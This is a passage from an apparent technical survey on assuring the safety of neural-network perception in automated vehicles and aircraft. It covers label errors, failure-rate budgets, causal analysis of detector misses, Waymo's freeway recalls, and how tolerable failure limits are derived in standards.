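The example's figure of one wrong label in 1,000 looks optimistic. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used image collections, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. Even when they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing labels amounted to between 2.4% and 7.3% of the original number of labels. Even the lowest figure is 12 times the whole target of 0.002, so no detector, however good, could pass a test with labels that poor.

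A company that prepares a safety test would check its labels more carefully than these collections' makers did, and a stop sign is easier to recognise than a half-hidden bicycle. Labels that name the wrong type of object were also much rarer, at 0.1% to 1.2%. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) describe a tool for traffic sign images in which an algorithm flags suspicious labels and people correct them. They count this work towards the branch about effort. But in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) tested several such algorithms on pedestrians in the KITTI collection, and even the best missed up to 66% of the label errors.

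People can also do all the labelling by hand. In the KITTI study, annotators needed nearly four minutes of work in total to find, outline and check each pedestrian. At that rate, 100,000 stop signs would take about 6,300 hours, which a car maker could afford. The labels might still not be complete enough, because the new labels in the 2026 study left out 3.8% of visible objects in the best of the four collections, although that count includes very small objects.

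Developers can easily forget labels when there is no term for them. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, wrote an argument that a pedestrian detector is safe if the software enlarges each of its boxes to 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. They based it on the claims that the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data and that the training data faithfully represent the operating domain. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, could not derive the conclusion until they added the claim that each label surrounds the pedestrian. Even complete certainty about the two original claims would therefore not have proved that the boxes cover the pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a confidence calculated from such an argument is at best an upper bound.

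### How good is the estimate of use outside the scope?

The least reliable number in the budget is q. Kläs and colleagues would estimate it from records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed, with experts filling the gaps. If the experts estimate q at 0.0005 but its true value is 0.0015, a detector that barely passed with about 105 misses could have a total failure rate of 0.003, which is 50% above the target. The test results would not reveal this.

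The 99.99% confidence does not extend to this estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule for combining claims that may depend on one another is to add up the doubts. Under this rule, two bounds that each hold with 99.99% confidence both hold with at least 99.98% confidence. If the experts are 95% sure that q is no higher than 0.0005, the rule guarantees only about 95% confidence in the whole argument, and testing ten times as many images would barely change that. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to make their estimates pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence. An expert who did this would be wrong about once in 10,000 such estimates, and nobody has made enough of them to demonstrate that error rate.

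The formula counts every image from France as a failure, although the detector would probably recognise most French stop signs, which are the same red octagons as German ones. This pessimistic assumption can compensate for an estimate of q that is somewhat too low, as long as most of the outside images resemble German ones.

Data from cars in service could replace some of the guesswork. Wolny and colleagues suggest starting with a few supervised vehicles, checking the assumptions of the safety argument against what happens on the road, and allowing more as the assumptions hold up. A fleet's position records would soon show how often cars leave Germany. Learning how often they encounter a redesigned sign would take longer, because someone first has to notice that the sign is new. Sorokos, Frey and Reich (2025) observe that methods for challenging an assurance case during operation do not yet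 use field data.

The effect of an error in q also depends on how strict the target is. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) also holds that an image classifier in a safety-critical system has a maximum failure rate, but its example is a car that tolerates one failure in a billion images. A q of 0.0005 would be 500,000 times that limit. Developers can therefore use this budget only where other parts of the system catch most of the network's failures, so that the network's own target can be as lenient as 0.002.

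## The view that measured failures should be traced to causes and safety measures

The stop-sign budget can show that a detector is not good enough, but it doesn't explain why the detector misses signs. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, focuses on the causes. Burton accepts that a safety argument for a trained network needs statistics about its failure rate, but holds that developers can measure the probability of failure directly only in trivial cases. In all other cases, Burton argues, the failures they count are mainly useful for finding the network's insufficiencies and choosing safety measures against them.

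### What a test result stands for

Burton writes a safety requirement as a contract that lists assumptions about the inputs and the guarantees the network must meet whenever those assumptions hold. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets out such requirements for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The assumptions are that the car is on a British road and that it is daylight. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near it, place each one within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss any one pedestrian in at most one image out of five.

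The 50-metre requirement is meant to let the car stop comfortably from 60 km/h. The arithmetic behind it is wrong, because the assumed braking would stop the car in about 25 metres and feel harsh. Gentle braking at 2.8 m/s² does take 50 metres, so the requirement itself is sensible.

Nobody can check a guarantee on every possible image, so Burton asks only that it hold often enough:

P(guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ AC

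Here AC is the acceptance criterion, 1 minus the tolerable failure limit. Nobody knows the operational profile exactly, so instead of the true probability, developers use the share of test inputs on which the guarantee holds. The two agree if every test input represents an equal share of real traffic.

Burton adds that failures cluster in certain inputs, so a test can easily give the wrong rate. Drawing test images at random from real use would weaken this argument, because the share of failures would then estimate the true rate however the failures cluster. But Abrecht and colleagues consider such a sample very difficult to obtain for anything as varied as street images. Kläs and colleagues, who favour numerical limits, also had to reserve part of their budget for images that nobody can sample.

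### From cause to unsafe action

The chain from a weakness to a hazard starts with an insufficiency that a triggering input exposes. Burton adds an earlier step, the cause of the insufficiency, which is usually a limitation in the training data or in the network's design. For example, a network may detect riders of electric scooters poorly because its developers collected the training images before such scooters were common.

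Burton also includes post-processing, the software that checks the network's outputs before the car acts on them. It might ignore a pedestrian detected in only one image. A wrong output becomes dangerous only if post-processing fails to compensate for it. Developers can therefore use design-time measures, such as new training data, to address the causes of wrong outputs, and operation-time measures, such as a comparison with radar, to stop those outputs from leading to unsafe actions.

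Abrecht and colleagues explain that developers need to know what caused a wrong output, because very different inputs can produce the same one and each may call for a different remedy. For example, a detector may miss a stop sign because someone has stuck a pattern on it that misleads networks, in which case training on manipulated images could help. If the detector missed the sign because the sign's design is new, the developers need pictures of the new design.

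### Four kinds of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a safety argument into four kinds, one of which is the residual failure rate measured in tests like the one on 100,000 stop signs.

Developers can test for a suspected insufficiency by adding rain, blur or noise to the test images and measuring how many more pedestrians the network misses. They can also check whether misses occur singly or in runs, since post-processing can often fill in a miss in one image but is less reliable when there are ten in a row. Post-processing also detects false positives more easily than misses, so Burton suggests that developers may benefit from accepting scattered false positives in return for fewer misses.

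Developers apply design-time measures to the data or the network. They often cannot tell how much one measure lowered the failure rate, so as evidence they show how thoroughly they applied it, for instance what fraction of the listed road and weather conditions their training images cover. This is weak evidence on its own, because a network can miss cyclists even if its training images cover the whole list. Burton relies on failure rates and targeted tests to confirm that the measures worked.

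Diagnostic coverage is the usual figure for safety measures that act during operation. It is the share of a given class of wrong outputs that the measure catches. If a camera network misses 60 cyclists and a comparison with radar reveals 45 of them, the diagnostic coverage for missed cyclists is 75%. Each class of wrong output needs its own figure, because a check that removes most false pedestrian detections may not catch any missed pedestrians.

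To combine the evidence, Burton sets a target for each tested property of the network and a required diagnostic coverage for each class of wrong output. If the results meet all of them, the developers infer that the whole system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. It is larger than any inference in the stop-sign budget, whose terms add up to a total failure rate, because no formula converts a network's resistance to blur into misses per encounter. Burton asks researchers who propose a safety method to show that it also lowers the overall rate of safety-related failures, and admits that the field has not yet agreed whether such networks can meet the safety requirements.

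### From a list of misses to a safety measure

In practice, developers start with a list of failures. They group the failures by condition, rank the groups by frequency and potential harm, and look for each group's cause. They then pick a safety measure from a catalogue and test whether it works.

Grouping results by condition requires recording the conditions for every test image and every pedestrian in it, such as brightness, distance and how much of the person is visible. Gauerhof and colleagues grouped a pedestrian detector's results by the person's height in the image and how much of the person was blocked from view. They scored the detector on JAAD, a public collection of street videos, using a miss rate averaged over several thresholds.

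| Height in the image (pixels) | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

The detector did worst on the smallest figures, mostly the people farthest away. A likely cause is that most of the images in the data show pedestrians very close to the car, although the requirement is to detect them from 50 metres. The obvious measure is to collect images of more distant pedestrians, but Gauerhof and colleagues did not retrain the detector, so how much this would help is unknown. Distance also can't explain why the miss rate rises again for the tallest figures.

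They found other gaps by comparing the data with their list of requirements. The collection had no images of fog, although the operating domain included it, and no images of people running or carrying umbrellas. Grouping the test results could not have revealed these gaps, because the test images came from the same collection, so a developer who looks only at measured failures will miss such causes.

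Sometimes the first grouping only hints at the cause. The developers of another pedestrian detector used an interactive tool to plot each person's height in pixels against how well the network's output overlapped the label. Taller figures generally scored better, as expected, but a few tall ones scored badly. The developers selected those points, looked at the corresponding images, and found that some of the people counted as pedestrians were riding bicycles.

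That gave the developers a hypothesis, which they could test by comparing cyclists with walkers of the same height. If the network does detect cyclists poorly, the training images may contain too few of them, or the people who labelled the images may have marked some riders as pedestrians and left others out. Adding images of cyclists would help in the first case, but in the second someone would have to correct the labels.

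Once the developers know the cause, they can consult a catalogue. Burton gives a short one for pedestrian detection, which includes these entries:

| Wrong output | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | poor generalisation | incomplete specification | balanced training set | comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | lack of robustness | sensitivity to minor changes in the input | training on manipulated images | certificates of robustness |
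| Nonexistent pedestrian | poor generalisation | inputs that differ from the training data | none | detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Wrong class of object | poor generalisation | incomplete specification | balanced training set | none |

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers from German car companies, suppliers and institutes, gives a much longer catalogue of methods. Random erasing, for example, blanks out parts of the training images so that the network learns to cope with partly hidden objects. Active learning selects the unlabelled images on which the network is least certain for people to label first. Houben and colleagues caution that most studies of active learning are academic and that its suitability for human labellers is unclear. They also conclude that most methods address only one insufficiency, so developers should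 expect to need several.

Before anyone applies a measure, a test engineer decides how to judge its effect, and a data engineer checks that there are enough suitable images for a statistically meaningful result. If the measure works well enough, the developers keep it and the safety engineer can use the test result in the safety argument. Otherwise, the developers can combine it with another measure or replace it.

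### An invented example with 120 misses

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 120 people in 10,000 encounters, and the engineers sort each miss into exactly one of three groups. The last column shows how many misses involved a person so close to the car's path that the car would have had to brake hard.

| Group | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Misses that would need hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
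| Cyclists | 600 | 60 | 10% | 12 |
| People in rain at night | 400 | 40 | 10% | 20 |
| Partly hidden people | 250 | 20 | 8% | 16 |
| Everyone else | 8,750 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% | 48 |

Cyclists account for half of the misses but only a quarter of the dangerous ones. The engineers should start with rain at night, then partly hidden people, and leave cyclists until last unless those misses are easy to fix.

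The engineers first add more images of rain at night to the training data, but the miss rate hardly changes. When they inspect the images, they find that drops on the lens and reflections on the road make many of the people almost invisible, even to them. More data will not help much with that, so they restrict the car from driving itself in rain at night. This removes 400 encounters and 40 misses, but it also makes the car less useful. Burton expects that for many applications, developers will not find a convincing safety argument without such restrictions.

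The camera also captures little of a partly hidden person, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a single type of sensor may be unable to learn to detect a strongly hidden pedestrian. The engineers decide to slow the car from 30 to 20 km/h beside parked cars. If the car detects a person only 10 metres ahead, it then needs to decelerate at 1.9 m/s² instead of 4.6 m/s², according to the braking formula of Kaul and colleagues. Fewer of the network's misses become hazards, although it still misses just as many people.

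The failures with cyclists come from the training data. Only 200 of the 50,000 people in the training images (0.4%) are on bicycles, while cyclists make up 6% of the encounters. The engineers collect and label several thousand more examples of cyclists and retrain the network.

They could have lowered the detector's threshold instead, without looking into any causes, but at the usual price of more false positives.

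### Why the retest needs fresh data

The engineers now want to know whether the retrained network detects cyclists better. If they added the 60 missed cyclists to the training data, they would learn little from testing the network on those 60, as with the repaired programs that Daniels and Tudor describe.

The old test images are a poor choice even if the engineers never trained on them. Suppose they retrain the network ten times with different settings, and every version has a true miss rate of 5% for cyclists. Among 600 cyclists, a version misses 30 on average, but some do better by luck. If their misses are independent, the best of the ten will miss only about 22, a measured rate below 4%. On new images, that version would again miss about 5%. Luck also affects which groups the engineers worked on, since they chose the ones with the most misses. Some of those groups will have lower miss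 rates on new images even if the engineers change nothing.

Abrecht and colleagues recommend a hold-out set of test images that the developers never see. They cite research suggesting that developers who reuse a test set may still pick the right version of a network, but can no longer trust the failure rate they measure. The engineers therefore need one set of images in which they can study every miss, and another that they save for the final test.

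In the example, the engineers collect 9,600 new encounters, none of them on rainy nights. The retrained network misses 40, or 0.42%: 15 of 600 cyclists, 20 of 250 partly hidden people and 5 people in ordinary daylight. The engineers should also run the old network on the same images. If that network detects the 5 people missed in daylight, the retraining probably caused those misses. Abrecht and colleagues mention that training a network to resist manipulated images can likewise make it worse on ordinary ones. The engineers would keep the new training data, since it cut the miss rate for cyclists from 10% to 2.5%, and look into the daylight misses next.

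### Ranking weaknesses before there are any counts

At the start of a project there are no failures to count, so developers have to rank insufficiencies by judgement. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) does this for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time and perceive the road through cameras. It takes five limitations of deep networks from Sämann and colleagues and rates the hazards from each using the severity, exposure and controllability grades of ISO 26262. It also gives each limitation security ratings, based on how much damage an attack exploiting it could do and how feasible the attack is. The table gives the highest security rating for each limitation.

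| Limitation | Hazard | Highest security risk | Proposed treatments include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | The car fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions and hits it | high | more varied training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Lack of robustness | Manipulated input causes a wrong classification | high | training on manipulated images |
| Lack of efficiency | The output comes too late for the car to brake or steer | medium | a faster network |
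| Lack of explainability | Developers cannot find hidden ways of failing | medium | methods that explain outputs, logging |
| Lack of plausibility | An impossible output, such as a false obstacle, triggers a wrong manoeuvre | medium | plausibility checks |

Pavlitska and colleagues also distinguish causes in the data or labels, which developers can often correct, from causes in how networks work, which are much harder to remove. A network's sensitivity to tiny manipulations may belong to the second group.

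They acknowledge that they based their ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts. The categories are also too broad for choosing a safety measure. In the invented example, misses of cyclists and misses in rain at night would both count as a lack of generalisation, yet one group needed new training data and the other a restriction on use. An assessment like this can help a team decide what to test first, and the team can then use the failure counts to correct the ranking.

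### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Developers also have to look for causes after failures in service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did so several times in 2026 and described its actions in recall filings with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns the risk of Waymo's cars encountering flooded roads where traffic moves fast. While Waymo worked on a final remedy, it stopped its cars from driving in additional conditions that made such an encounter more likely.

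NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers construction zones on freeways. On two days in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

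These causes call for different measures. Better training data might help a car that fails to recognise a closed lane, but not one that recognises the lane and enters it anyway to avoid something else. Waymo's new software addressed both causes and also slowed the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled its remote staff to give more help. It began installing the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The filing does not attribute the failures to a particular neural network or include test results for the new software.

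The measures did not stop the failures. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the department as saying that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the changes after May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

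Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, and Rivers reports that Waymo had already fixed this with new software. The other, concerning the closed lanes, still had no final remedy on 30 November, so the cars stayed off freeways.

Waymo followed much of the procedure. It grouped the incidents, named causes, chose measures for each and restricted use in the meantime. Either the diagnosis or the test of the remedy went wrong, but it isn't clear from the published facts which. An outsider also can't calculate a failure rate from the eleven incidents without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly, and so can't tell whether the June software made such incidents rarer. Waymo's claim of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers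 doesn't answer this, since it covers all kinds of roads.

### Causes that nobody has listed

Critics can object that the approach depends on a list of causes that nobody can prove complete. Engineers can remedy every cause on the list, and the network may still fail for a reason nobody thought of. Abrecht and colleagues agree that nobody can anticipate all the rare cases on public roads, especially since some differ from ordinary scenes only in small pixel patterns that no one would think to describe.

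They reply that the problem affects every automated driving system, with or without a neural network, and that ISO 21448 already deals with it. The standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in service to check that estimate and discover new risks as traffic changes.

Failure counts can help with this estimate, because a test on randomly chosen encounters counts misses whatever their cause. In the fresh test of the invented example, 5 of the 40 misses belonged to none of the known groups, so about an eighth of the remaining failures came from causes not yet on the list. If that share stays high from one fresh test to the next, the engineers still know too little about their network. They need the numerical approach to measure this share, so the two views are less opposed than they appear.

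Such a test cannot include road users or signs that do not exist yet, so monitoring has to find them, which works only if someone notices the failure. A robotaxi in a closed lane is easy to notice. But if the network misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car drives on as usual, and nobody learns of the miss unless another sensor detected the person and the company compares the two records.

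## Where a tolerable failure limit comes from

A failure rate, whether it comes from a test or from cars in service, is only useful when compared with a limit. Kläs and colleagues took their limit of 0.002 misses per image as given. Engineers who have to find such a limit usually decide how much risk of harm from the whole car or aircraft is acceptable, then calculate how often one component may fail without exceeding that risk. The assumptions in this calculation can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

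### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sets failure limits for whole safety functions. The limit is per demand for a function that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for one that acts often or continuously. Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* lists the upper end of each range.

| Level | Highest failure rate per demand | Highest failure rate per hour |
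|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The two columns agree for a function that has to act about once a year, because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. They differ widely for a pedestrian detector. If a car encounters 100 pedestrians an hour and misses 1 in 10,000, it meets the per-demand limit for SIL 4. But it also misses someone every 100 hours on average, a rate a million times the hourly limit for the same level. A developer who uses the per-demand column can therefore rate a poor detector as SIL 4.

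The bands do not determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a boiler overheats once in 10 years, and its owner and the regulator will accept explosions only if they happen less than once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system must then fail in fewer than 1 of 1,000 demands, which is SIL 3. This requirement is calculated from the 10,000-year limit, which the standard does not provide.

### How much risk people already accept

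Aviation regulators based their failure limits on accident records. They set a limit and a development assurance level (DAL, as used in DO-178C) for each hazard according to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | clearly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
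| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

When regulators worked out the last figure, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a target of 1 in 10 million hours for all such failures. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic hazards and divided the target equally among them. They acknowledge in their guidance that the number 100 is arbitrary. The resulting limit of 1 in a billion hours applies to each hazard, and several components may contribute to the same hazard, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* describes it as a limit for each key component.

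The limits also depend on the accident rates people are used to. American guidance for the smallest single-engine aircraft allows a catastrophic hazard up to once per million flight hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for airliners, because these aircraft already have far more accidents.

European railway engineers have another method, called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15 in rich countries, which the engineers take to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that to anyone's risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The twentieth is a convention based on the idea that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems. For someone who uses the system for an hour a day, the limit comes to about 2.7 deaths per 100 million hours of use.

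Automated cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Lala, 2021) uses a rate of 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours of driving, based on US figures for 2020. This is about 20 times the railway figure, but the comparison is rough because the railway figure is the risk to a single person, while the driving figure counts every death. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts severe accidents instead and puts the human rate at one per 100,000 hours.

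The result also depends on which drivers and roads developers choose for the comparison. A car that stays on motorways in good weather should do better than an average that includes icy country lanes. French railway and transit engineers have long required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. DGITM (2022), a report from the French government's transport directorate, does preparatory work for applying this comparison to automated road transport. It calculates accident rates from the national accident database, with separate figures for groups such as city buses and coaches outside the Paris region. An automated shuttle that replaces a city bus would then have to match the safety of the bus rather than that of the average car.

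The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that these vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The average accident rate doesn't represent a competent driver, because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Developers therefore have to choose a numerical limit before they can divide the allowance among components. The website GlobalAutoRegs, in its record of the forum's March session, describes the draft as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

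The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a similar arrangement in a draft EU regulation, under which authorities would assess and approve the acceptance criteria. It wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety themselves and manufacturers to show that they meet it. The objection has some force, because if the choice of principle can move a limit by a factor of 20, a manufacturer that makes the choice has much influence over whether its own car passes.

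### Road vehicle standards and the project led by China

ISO 21448 requires developers to define a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, which they can then divide among subsystems such as perception. The standard does not set the value, so developers choose one and may justify it by comparison with human drivers, by minimum endogenous mortality or by the British rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. They then set a validation target, such as a number of test hours without a certain event, to show that the car meets the criterion.

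ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 guidance on AI in road vehicles, starts where that analysis ends. Developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component. A market-research publication, *Vehicle Functional Safety and Safety Of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF) Research Report* (2025), lists the main subjects of ISO/PAS 8800 as the safety lifecycle, requirements, design and verification, safety analysis and data. These subjects mostly concern method, and the guidance gives no general figure for how many pedestrians a network may miss.

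A planned international standard on the safety of AI in cars is meant to supply figures. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that China's standards administration approved the start of the project in September 2026. It is the first in this field under Chinese leadership, with experts from China and the United States leading it jointly and others from Germany, France and Japan taking part. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says that the failure rate is one of the most important measures for automated driving and may be at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers must then divide this figure among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

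How strict the figure is depends on what counts as an incident, which Li does not define. If an incident means a severe accident, the limit is ten times the rate that Popov and colleagues give for human drivers, and looser than the loosest hourly limit in IEC 61508. If incidents include every emergency stop or scraped bumper, the limit could be strict. At 100 km/h, the limit equals the target that Abbaspour and colleagues propose, one undesired event per million kilometres. The project has just begun, so the final standard may contain a different number.

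Dividing the limit among components is hard because each component's limit depends heavily on how many of its failures cause incidents. Suppose a developer gives pedestrian detection a tenth of Li's allowance, or one incident per 100,000 hours, and the car encounters 20 pedestrians an hour. If every miss caused an incident, the detector could miss only 1 pedestrian in 2 million, and no pedestrian detector described so far comes close to that. Most misses do not cause an incident, so the detector could miss more pedestrians than that and still stay within its allowance.

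### How many misses lead to an accident

Lala calculates the limit that results when a developer ignores this. The calculation divides the human rate of 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours by the number of safety-critical decisions a car makes in an hour, such as whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or a person. With 10 such decisions an hour, on a motorway in good visibility, the network can be allowed to wrongly dismiss a person in about 1 in 18 million decisions. With 100 an hour, in city traffic or bad weather, the limit is about 1 in 180 million. Lala adds that a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 counts as excellent for most learning algorithms. Even 1 in 10,000 is about 1,800 times the motorway limit.

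This calculation in effect treats every wrong decision as a death. Popov and colleagues at City, University of London, and Intel built a model that drops this assumption. In the model, a car is either in ordinary traffic or in a "road hazard", a dangerous situation such as following another car too closely. The car may detect the hazard at once, late or not at all, and each case has its own probability of an accident.

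To find out how often dangerous situations arise, the researchers used more than 100 hours of drone recordings from German motorways and selected traffic moving at 100 to 130 km/h. They counted a situation as dangerous when two cars would collide within 5 seconds if the front one braked, or the rear one accelerated, at 2 m/s². They found more than 16,000 such situations. On average, each lasted 4.2 seconds and the next began 18 seconds after it ended, which gives about 161 an hour.

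When perception failures are the only cause of accidents, the model comes close to a simple product:

accidents per hour = dangerous situations per hour × P(overlooked) × P(accident, if overlooked)

Suppose the car initially overlooks 1 in 10,000 dangerous situations. With the lowest values that Popov and colleagues assume, about 1.1 in 10,000 overlooked situations end in an accident. At 161 dangerous situations per hour, the accident rate is 161 × 0.0001 × 0.00011, or about 1.8 per million hours. This is well below the human rate of 10 severe accidents per million hours, even though perception fails once every 62 hours. Popov and colleagues conclude that perception may fail more often than the car may crash, because failures in harmless traffic have no consequences.

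The conclusion is sound, and it explains how a component can have a limit as lenient as 0.002 when the limit for the whole car is much stricter. The size of the effect is far less certain, because Popov and colleagues had no data on the probability that an overlooked situation leads to an accident, so they assumed a range of values. The following table varies only that probability and keeps their 161 situations an hour and the human accident rate fixed.

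| Share of overlooked situations that end in an accident | Situations the car may overlook |
|---|---|
| 1.1 in 10,000, as in the model | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 160,000 |
| All of them, as in Lala's calculation | 1 in 16 million |

The motorway data support only a small part of the leniency in the first row. Cars in the recordings spent about 19% of the time in dangerous situations. If perception failed at random moments, about 81% of the failures would happen outside those situations, which would loosen the limit by a factor of five. The rest of the leniency comes from assuming that nearly all failures in dangerous situations also end well. Failures may also not occur at random moments. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous surroundings, such as heavy rain, may be especially hard for perception.

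Some of their other findings follow from how they built the model. For example, they report that how long the car fails to detect a danger has almost no effect on safety, but in the model, the probability of an accident is the same whether the failure lasts one second or three. On a real motorway, a car at 120 km/h travels another 67 metres in those two extra seconds.

The model also has components that can't be given a lenient limit. One is the part that brakes or steers away once the car has recognised a danger. If that part lets 1 in a million recognised dangers end in an accident, the car has about 160 accidents per million hours, 16 times the human rate. Harmless traffic doesn't make this limit more lenient, because the model counts only the part's failures that end in an accident.

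Developers could replace the assumed probabilities with data from cars in service, as Popov and colleagues suggest. A car that detects an obstacle late can record how late the detection was and what happened next. Accidents after a miss are rare, so it might take even a large fleet a long time to collect enough data for a reliable estimate of their probability. Until then, a developer who uses such a model to justify a lenient limit should show how the limit changes if an accident after a miss is ten or a hundred times more likely than assumed.

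### The unfinished aviation standard

Aviation has precise limits for hazards but no finished standard for applying them to neural networks. In 2019, the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its main document will be published as ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies to the US aviation regulator, the draft first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than DAL C, so developers cannot use it for a network whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects.

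The committee has fallen behind schedule. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The group next meets on 7 December. Worked examples of using the standard should follow by the end of June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the regulations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. As of September, it had not published its responses. The first proposal contains general requirements, and a second will adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

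The presentation includes both sides of the old dispute about software. One line treats a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, much as Daniels and Tudor would. Another equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. Developers who follow the second need to know what those thresholds should be. Pai, whose work has informed the committee's, observes that existing guidance does not explain how to derive them from the limit for a hazard, and offers a method.

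### From an aircraft hazard to a single image

In Pai's example of the "No Entry" signs, the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves and the alert is only a backup, so a malfunction of the alert counts as minor. The tolerable failure limit for a single image is then derived from the limit for the alert.

| Step | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction of the alert | minor severity | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
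| The same per flight | flights of 4 hours | 4 in 1,000 flights |
| Share for the component with the network | budget in the fault tree | 4 in 10,000 flights |
| Overlooked sign per taxi operation | 2 signs per flight | 2 in 10,000 |
| Missed sign in a single image | 12 images, 6 detections needed | about 12.4 in 100 |
| Requirement for the network | safety margin | 10 in 100 |

In the fault tree, the component gets a tenth of the alert's failure budget, and the rest is for other causes such as hardware failures. Pai takes these budgets from other researchers' earlier analysis of the same system.

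The figure of 12 images comes from the aircraft's stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), and the network has to start detecting the sign from 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. That leaves the network 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, which is enough for 12 images at about ten a second.

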